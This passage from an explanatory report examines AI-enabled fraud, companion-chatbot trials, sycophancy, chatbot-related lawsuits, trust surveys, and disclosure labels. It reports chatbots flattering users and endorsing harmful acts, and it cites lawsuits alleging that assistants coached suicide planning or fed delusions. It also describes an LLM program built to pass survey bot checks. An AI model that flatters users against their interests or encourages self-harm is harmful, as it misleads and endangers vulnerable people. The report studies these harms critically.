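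Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and that its victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. An employee, often in accounting, would receive an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The defendants then called the employee by phone or video, using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes the executive's image. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom a member of the group also impersonated. Soall allegedly played British lawyers with the help of a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The lawyer told the employee where to wire the money, and the group converted it into cryptocurrency.

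These are accusations, and all three defendants were still awaiting extradition from Spain or the United Kingdom at the time of the announcement. The allegations also don't show how much of the $129 million depended on AI. Criminals had long committed the same fraud using only a telephone. Fox News reported on Israeli suspects accused of calling European companies and posing as senior executives. The report didn't mention AI, and it put worldwide losses from such scams at $1.8 billion over two years. A cloned voice probably helps most when the employee knows what the executive sounds like.

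The indictment suggests that the FBI's AI label misses a lot. The $129 million in the indictment is more than four times the $30.3 million in AI-related business email losses that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and some of the alleged victims were outside the United States and may have reported the crime elsewhere. Even so, a single group accounting for so much money makes it hard to believe that the 135 complaints were close to a full count.

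In all three cases, AI supplied a copy of a real person, and as far as anyone has established, people handled any conversation that was needed. Conversational fakes may still be common, because an invented person is harder to expose than a copy of a real one. When a fraudster copies a chief executive, the real executive can deny making the call, so the company learns that it was fake. An invented widow on a dating site has no real counterpart who can do this, and her victim may realize that she lied without ever learning whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. Public cases will therefore tend to feature copies of well-known people, even if invented people do more damage.

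### Alarming numbers from people who sell protection

Companies that sell security products have good data on attacks, but they also gain when customers are worried. Resemble AI, which sells voice generation and deepfake detection, includes the Poipet network in its list of incidents as *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes*. OpenAI's report describes text and still images but no cloned voices or faked videos, so counting the entries in such a list would overstate how common cloned voices and faked videos are. Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* follows OpenAI's report more closely, then presents the case as support for Bitdefender's own report on scams.

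Growth rates are especially easy to misuse. *AI-Powered Fraud and DOJ's Expanding Enforcement Toolkit*, a briefing from the law firm Dynamis LLP, repeats a claim that deepfake fraud attempts grew by 3,000% in 2023 and attributes it only to "recent industry reports". An increase of 3,000% could mean a rise from ten attempts to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. The briefing also says that deepfakes are linked to one in 20 failed identity checks. A failed check usually stops somebody, so this figure doesn't measure how many deepfakes got through or what they cost.

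Others generalise from one striking detail. Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud* describes managers at a telecommunications company who allegedly hired someone to impersonate a former employee, then used face-swapping software when the personnel department asked for a video call. The blog cites this as further proof that "almost all fraud and scams now use some form of AI". But much of the alleged $20 million fraud was old-fashioned, and the face swap was a late attempt to hide it. In one part, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants bought cable for about $500,000 and told the parent company that it had cost $2.9 million.

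### The $40 billion forecast

In 2024, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The $40 billion includes fraud committed without AI, but people often repeat it as the expected cost of AI fraud. Read that way, the forecast looks absurd, because the FBI's $893 million would have to grow about 45-fold in two years.

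But the starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all online crime in 2023, so the FBI's total is a better comparison for the forecast. Steady growth from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027 would have meant about $16.5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion. The forecast has been fairly accurate so far, though it is starting to exceed recorded losses. Losses would have to rise by 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. If they keep growing at the 2025 rate, they will reach about $33 billion.

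A forecast that gets the total right can still be wrong about the cause. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, too late to have much effect on that year's crime.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
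| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew faster in the two years before chatbots became widely available than in any year since. This doesn't rule out an effect of AI, since growth might have slowed even more without it, and a 26% rise in a large total can add more money than a 64% rise in a small one. But cryptocurrency, the expansion of the scam compounds and greater willingness to report could all have raised the totals without language models. Even if losses reach $40 billion in 2027, that alone won't show that AI was responsible.

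## Trials and case reports on companion chatbots

People who use a companion chatbot usually know it is software, so any harm it does them can't come from a false identity. Researchers have tested whether these chatbots make people more or less lonely, how attached people become to them, and whether their flattery affects people's judgement. Most trials used a general-purpose assistant or a chatbot built for the experiment. Commercial companions such as Replika and Character.AI have had less testing.

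### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults agreed to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of topic. One version used text, one spoke in a neutral voice and one spoke in a more expressive "engaging" voice. Some participants discussed whatever they liked, some answered a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest discussed impersonal subjects such as the history of technology.

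Participants rated their loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and their emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as distress at being separated from it, from 1 to 5. Differences between conditions were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers estimated that people who spoke ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, and about 0.1 points less dependent. People given personal questions to discuss ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent.

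The adjustment for time spent using the chatbot makes the result for voice harder to interpret. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. If longer use is harmful, the adjustment leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking, and including that harm could eliminate the overall benefit.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent socialising. But every participant used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

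### Why heavy users were lonelier

Participants could talk for longer than five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. Those who talked most ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

This is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to be a heavy user. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also use the chatbot more, and you couldn't tell this from their first-week scores. The trial therefore gives good evidence that voice and topic make little difference over a month, but much weaker evidence that long conversations do harm.

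Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated four months later. Use did not predict a significant drop in social connection, which is a more stable trait. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with people.

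These results make it less likely that loneliness increases chatbot use while chatbot use has no effect on loneliness. They don't rule out a common cause, such as moving to a new city, that first leads someone to use a chatbot and then leaves them isolated for months.

### When a companion reduces loneliness

The most favourable experiments measured loneliness right after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one of five activities.

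| Activity for 15 minutes | People counted | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-3, reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, even among people who knew it was a chatbot. Loneliness fell more among those who thought it was human, but this doesn't show that the deception helped. Only 37% of the people told that they would meet a human believed it, and the researchers excluded the rest. Those who remained had also started out lonelier, so their loneliness had more room to fall.

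The human partner was a stranger recruited through the same website, which is a low standard for companionship. De Freitas and colleagues also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing question, but they report that the results held with these people included.

In a longer experiment, the team built a companion on GPT-4, gave it a memory and told it to be caring. Over a week, people who talked with it for 15 minutes a day reported less loneliness than a control group that only answered questions about loneliness. The companion group's daily task took 20 minutes and the control group's took about a minute and a half, so some of the difference could come from having something absorbing to do, or from expecting the companion to help.

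*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia study in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks either chatting daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, though Sam's users were in a better mood after chatting than the journal writers were after writing.

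Sam, the chatbot, expressed more empathy than the human partners, who were fellow students. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to give support, and a chatbot doesn't need any. That is a reasonable guess, but the students differed from Sam in other ways too. They could become friends with the participants and see them at lectures.

The two sets of results are compatible, because feeling better after a chat is a different outcome from being less lonely two weeks later, and a chatbot can help more than doing nothing but less than a person would. Dunn, who also worked on the student trial, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you're starving and nothing else is available.

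That comparison suggests that chatbots might help people with few other options, such as the isolated older adults Dunn mentions, but the evidence for that group is thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with a total of 190 participants. The estimated effect was a drop in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a drop of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the trials are consistent with anything from a very large benefit to serious harm.

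### Trials of using a chatbot more, or not at all

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion product, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the quality of their social lives. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported that it had affected their relationships more. This pattern is also a correlation, because the study did not randomly assign how much people wanted company.

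A much larger trial found harm. Economists in the CESifo research network asked half of 12,365 French adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and somewhat more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that talking to an AI may sometimes prolong brooding and make a person less inclined to go out.

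A trial this large can detect changes that most individuals would hardly notice. But because the researchers assigned the conversations at random, its results are better evidence of harm than any comparison of heavy and light users.

Kraut and Yang (2026) ran the opposite experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, having 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they started using AI again.

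Yet 84% of these people said they used AI most often for productivity. In their written answers, participants described asking other people for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. Chatbots may therefore reduce human contact even when people don't use them as companions, because getting help with a spreadsheet from a chatbot removes a reason to talk to a colleague. If so, making chatbots less human-like would not fully solve the problem. However, the effect on loneliness was small, with a p-value of 0.03, and participants who gave up AI for two weeks knew they were doing so and may have expected to feel better.

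### Enjoying a chatbot less and missing it more

A chatbot could also keep people coming back without doing them any good. To test this, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, that goes with joking, expressing emotion, claiming human experiences and showing interest in the user. Adding this pattern while the model writes makes it warmer, and subtracting it makes it colder. They tested five versions, with the amount added, λ, ranging from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). Users can't easily talk the model out of this setting, though they might talk it out of a written instruction.

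The researchers then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional or political topics.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. But sadness when the conversations ended, measured weekly, increased over the month and averaged six points higher with the warm versions. Warmth also made people more interested in having an AI companion in future. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

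Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, more than halfway from Llama's default to that peak.

After four weeks, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, but it had changed how they thought of the chatbot. Everyone knew it was an AI, and on average people still saw it as more of a tool than a friend. But those with a warm version rated it 14 points closer to "friend" on a tool-to-friend scale than those with a cold version did, and they were somewhat more inclined to believe that AI can really be conscious. Telling people that their partner is artificial evidently doesn't stop them from becoming attached to it.

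About 23% of participants came to enjoy the chatbot less while missing it more, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the topic was emotional. These are trends in questionnaire answers and fall far short of addiction. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the word games proved more habit-forming than Replika.

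People told to discuss emotional matters with the chatbot finished 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than those told to discuss politics. In the French trial and the trial by MIT and OpenAI, people told to talk with a chatbot about their own lives also did slightly worse than the comparison group.

Answering questions about one's problems every day could lower a person's mood whoever is listening, so the chatbot may not be the cause of this. None of the three trials had a comparison group that discussed the same things with a human or wrote about them in a diary. The Canadian study did have a diary group, and Sam's users did no worse than the diarists. A fair test would ask everyone the same personal questions and vary only who or what replied.

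### Flattery and willingness to apologise

Chatbot advice can do harm even when the user never becomes attached to the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how sycophancy affects people during a quarrel.

The researchers first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. When shown statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

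Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real quarrel from their past. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

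| Experiment | Increase in feeling in the right | Decrease in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 1.04 | 0.49 |

The figures are the difference between people who received flattering replies and those who received disapproving ones. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones.

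Neither a friendlier tone nor the label changed these judgements, although people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. As with attachment, then, knowing that the adviser was artificial gave people little protection.

The experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery, because they had no neutral condition. A disapproving reply may have made people more apologetic than they would have been with no advice. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers tended to take them as approval. Who was at fault in the real quarrels is also unclear, since nobody heard from the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. People rated their intentions immediately afterwards, so the effect on what they did later is unknown.

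Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot that wrote them, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery. Users can't easily notice it, and some participants described a flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest".

Chatbots can also help people face a conflict. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who used the AI for something unrelated. So the effect on a relationship may depend on whether people ask the chatbot who was right or how to start the conversation.

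### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked the British participants, a representative sample of adults, how they used AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship.

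Company figures seem much lower because they count conversations rather than people. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional or personal in this sense, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Both figures can be right, since someone who asks Claude for help with code every day and for comfort twice a year is included in the one-third figure but adds almost nothing to the 2.9%.

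Surveys of American teenagers differ even more, largely because they measure different things. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that up to 70% have used AI companions. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of technology, in which nearly a third said they talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". The Pew Research Center found that 12% turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The 12% figure is the most relevant to dependence, since the 70% could include teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity.

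### What 0.15% of users means

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

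That number doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. People in crisis use popular products like everyone else. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, but 0.15% of users were already in crisis and wrote to it about that, OpenAI would count 1.2 million. If ChatGPT had caused the crisis in a tenth of these cases, the count would be the same, but ChatGPT would be responsible for 120,000 of the people in crisis that week. Many of the 1.2 million may also have been better off for having written to it.

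To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to know how often similar people reach the same state without a chatbot. The small percentage is also not reassuring, because 0.015% of users in the example is 120,000 people.

Mistakes by the software that scans the conversations could also change the estimate substantially. Wrongly flagging one user in a thousand would add about 800,000 people to it. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

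### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

The most serious claims about chatbots come from individual cases. The best known began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued the company's founders and Google. Garcia alleged that the app was a defective product and had caused his death. The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not legally a product.

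*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) follows the case through the court record. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as an alleged lack of age checks. She did not decide whether the allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and in October Garcia dropped the case permanently. Three other families who had sued the company did the same. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection that month.

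According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026. A settlement doesn't establish liability. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and painful for everyone.

Newer suits mostly concern general-purpose assistants, and all the claims described here are allegations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under consumer-protection law, and at least six more states followed on 14 October. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a separate suit against the company, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on a school-issued laptop,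 drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and coached her in planning suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

Other cases involve delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In June 2025, The New York Times reported on a Manhattan accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe, after long conversations with ChatGPT, that he was living in a simulation.

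The experiments on flattery make such accounts more plausible, because a model whose replies support the user's side of a quarrel might also support a delusion. But bipolar disorder can cause delusions without any chatbot, and a first episode of psychosis often has no obvious trigger. A person who is becoming ill may also start to use a chatbot obsessively, in which case the long conversations are a symptom.

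Unlike a trial, a chat log can prove that a chatbot encouraged someone who had just described a plan to die. In that case its safeguards failed at least once, whatever its average effect on other users. But the log can't show whether that person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. A collection of such cases also can't show how common the harm is, because lawyers choose the strongest ones, families may never find the conversations, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no grounds to sue.

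Trials have the opposite weakness. They measure averages well but can easily miss rare but serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 participants would have only an 18% chance of including at least one such person. The researchers would also be watching for trouble, as Kirk and colleagues were. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, therefore treats dependency and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the population.

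The companies could close much of this gap. When OpenAI or Google changes how a chatbot responds to distress, it could give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks before the rest and compare how often signs of crisis appear in each half. With hundreds of millions of users, the comparison would reveal even a harm that affects one in 10,000.

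## Trust in online conversation and the effects of disclosure

Dennett predicted that counterfeit people would wear down trust even among those who never met one. If he was right, repeated surveys should show trust starting to fall, or falling faster, after chatbots became common at the end of 2022.

### What repeated surveys show

The longest American series on trust comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked since 1972 whether most people can be trusted. The share who said yes fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, too early for capable chatbots to have caused the drop. It was still 34% when the Pew Research Center asked the question in 2023 and 2024.

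Trust in the internet also fell before chatbots could have been responsible. In an Ipsos poll of 20 countries in autumn 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, 63% of internet users said they trusted the internet, down 11 points from 2019. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news audiences in more than 40 countries every year. The share worried about telling real from fake online was 58% in 2021, 59% in 2024 and 58% in 2025.

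These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse, but they reveal little about slow damage to conversation, because none of the surveys measures whether people believe that a stranger who writes to them is human. The surveys could also miss the outcome Dennett feared most, in which people protect themselves by ignoring strangers. Someone who has stopped answering unknown senders may still tell a pollster that most people can be trusted. A messaging service could measure this more directly by tracking how often its users reply to a stranger's first message, although an increase in ordinary spam would also lower that rate.

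A single survey can't show a change. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 90% of Americans said that altered videos and images cause confusion. A pollster who got the same result today might blame chatbots, even though hardly anyone was using them in 2019.

### What suspicion does to real people

Experiments can test whether suspicion does harm even when nothing is fake. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. People trusted the hosts about equally whether they thought humans or AI had written all the profiles. But when they thought the set was mixed, they had less trust in hosts whose profiles they suspected were written by AI. Most of the internet now mixes human and AI writing, so an honest host who writes blandly may be suspected of using AI and lose bookings.

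Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found a similar effect in live chat in 2023, when they gave some pairs of people a tool that suggested replies. Those who used the suggestions wrote more positively, and their partners felt closer to them. But people who *suspected* their partner of using them judged that partner more harshly.

Warnings can also make people doubt authentic material. John Ternovski and colleagues warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings led people to think real videos were fake, and didn't make them better at spotting fakes. In another experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

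So the mechanism Dennett described exists, at least over the minutes that such experiments last.

### The liar's dividend

If people know that fakes are easy to make, a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend" in 2019. Schiff and colleagues cite Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of his insulting remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that the recordings were real. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and a claim that it was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

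Schiff and colleagues measured the dividend in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician from a written report or a video. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. One kind of statement suggested that nobody can know what is true these days. Another blamed political opponents and called on supporters to back the politician.

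Both kinds of false claim worked against written reports. In an article for Brookings, the researchers report that the claims cut opposition to the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. They worked across party lines and helped the politician more than an apology or silence. They mostly failed against video, though in one study the appeal to supporters did discredit a filmed scandal.

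The study is weaker evidence about AI than its name suggests. A plain denial that didn't mention misinformation was sometimes as effective as claiming the story was fake, so much of the dividend may come from denial itself, which helped politicians long before deepfakes. Belief in the scandal did not consistently fall, so some people may have supported the politician while still thinking the story was true. The researchers had expected the false claims to reduce general trust in the media, but they did not. In a further experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

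The result for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues finished these experiments before convincing video generators were widely available, and they suggest that false claims of deepfakes could become more effective as people become more aware of deepfakes.

Chat logs are written evidence, so they may be easy to disown. A man confronted with his own abusive messages can now say that a chatbot wrote them, and disproving this may take phone records or the messaging company's cooperation. The same doubt also affects innocent people, because anyone who argues an unpopular position online can be dismissed as a bot and has no simple way to prove they are human.

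### Bots in surveys

Surveys of trust depend on real people answering them. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that used a language model to fill in online questionnaires as an invented person with a consistent age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 of these fake responses, at about five cents each, could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

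This finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because the polls were very close and a few dozen people giving false answers could have had the same effect. It also shows only what is possible, since Westwood did not measure how many bots answer real surveys.

There is better evidence that real people use chatbots to answer for them. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. Only 44 workers took part, and chatbots are good at this kind of task. When Simone Zhang and colleagues asked people on Prolific, about a third said they had used a language model to help with open-ended survey questions.

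Such answers reflect a real person's opinions, but the wording is partly the model's and tends to be blander and more alike from one person to the next. This also matters for research on deeper fakes, because many of the experiments on persuasion and the Turing test recruited people from Prolific. A bot that clicked at random would make a real effect look smaller, because its answers would not depend on what the researcher had shown it. A bot that guessed the purpose of the study and answered to match could make an effect look larger.

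### How much text online is artificial

Estimates of the share of AI-written text vary widely depending on what researchers count. Ahrefs, a company that sells software for improving search rankings, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025. It concluded that 74% contained some AI-written text and 2.5% were written entirely by AI.

Detector errors add to the uncertainty, especially when the true share of AI-written posts is small. Suppose a detector flags a share *o* of all posts, including a share *d* of the AI-written ones and a share *f* of the human-written ones. If *s* is the true share of AI-written posts, then o = sd + (1 − s)f, so s = (o − f)/(d − f).

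Zhen Sun and colleagues collected about 2.4 million posts made on three sites between January 2022 and October 2024. At the start of that period, before ChatGPT existed, their detector flagged 1.3% of Reddit posts and 2.1% of Quora answers as AI-written. Nearly all of those flags were presumably mistakes, so these percentages estimate *f*. The table shows what the later figures imply if the detector catches 95% of AI-written posts.

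| Site | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, October 2024 | Implied true share, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Quora | 2.1% | 39.0% | 39.7% |

The correction halves the figure for Reddit but hardly changes the one for Quora. It assumes that the detector mislabels human writing as often as it used to, which may no longer be true if people have started to write like the chatbots they use.

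Quora rewards long, tidy answers, while much of Reddit is conversation. By late 2024, a large share of the answers on Quora were AI-generated but, as far as this detector could tell, very little of the writing on Reddit was. The Reddit figure may be too low, because detectors do worse on chat than on articles. The figures also measure AI text rather than artificial people, so they include sincere answers that someone asked ChatGPT to tidy up and miss fraudsters who run chatbots in private messages.

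### What a label changes

The main proposed remedy is disclosure. Researchers can test it by giving everyone the same message and telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did.

Labels matter most when people want sympathy. Yidan Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more "heard" than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they believed a message came from an AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine experiments with 6,282 participants, in which a language model wrote all the replies. People rated a reply as more empathetic and supportive if they thought a human had written it. Some chose to wait a long time for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately. People evidently value sympathy partly because somebody made the effort to offer it, so labeling a reply as AI-written makes it less valuable to them even when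 the words are the same.

Disclosure seems to matter less for arguments about policy. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled it as the work of an AI or a human expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although about 95% of those who saw one believed it. Similarly, in the experiments on conspiracy theories, it hardly mattered whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert, perhaps because people can judge an argument on its content.

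Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants apparently assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human had been involved, which is often wrong.

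The largest effect comes from a trial in which people were spending money. In 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues reported on more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either an employee or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as experienced employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, sales fell by about 80%. Customers were curt with it and bought less, apparently because they expected it to be less knowledgeable and less caring.

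Disclosure could therefore be a strong protection against an unwanted sale. But even an honest company might prefer to stay silent, since these customers turned down a service they would have bought from the same voice without the disclosure. The calls followed a fixed script and took place before modern chatbots, so people who are used to ChatGPT may react less strongly.

Labels do much less to limit attachment, as the month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots showed. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, adds that a labelled chatbot could still worsen someone's state of mind over months of conversations that each seem trivial. Krook also cites a study by Weiyan Shi and colleagues in which some people took a chatbot for a human even though it had been identified as a chatbot. In most of the labelling experiments, a label either lowered people's opinion of the message or changed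 nothing, which fits badly with Krook's claim that labels can deepen trust in an AI.

### When honest content has a broken label

A different approach is to label authentic material. Under the C2PA standard, developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, a camera or editing program attaches a signed provenance record to a picture. The record can include who made the picture, when, and how it was later edited. Anyone can check the signature to detect tampering with the record.

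*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) studied 595 people in Britain and the United States. Participants saw a Twitter-like feed and rated how much they trusted each picture or video and whether they believed the accompanying claim. They then saw the same feed with provenance records added and rated everything again.

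The records helped by making people more doubtful about deceptive media, particularly pictures assembled from several sources. But they sometimes made people more doubtful about honest media as well. People trusted and believed content less when its record was incomplete or invalid than when the same kind of content had an intact record. A record can break for innocent reasons, such as a newspaper using old software. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture, even though a picture with a valid signature can have a misleading caption and a true picture can be unsigned.

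They expect broken and missing records to be common for a long time after such a system is introduced, so this problem could affect a lot of honest material. Changing the wording or the design of the labels made no significant difference. The approach is even less promising for chat, because copying text into a message removes any attached record.

### Who has to disclose

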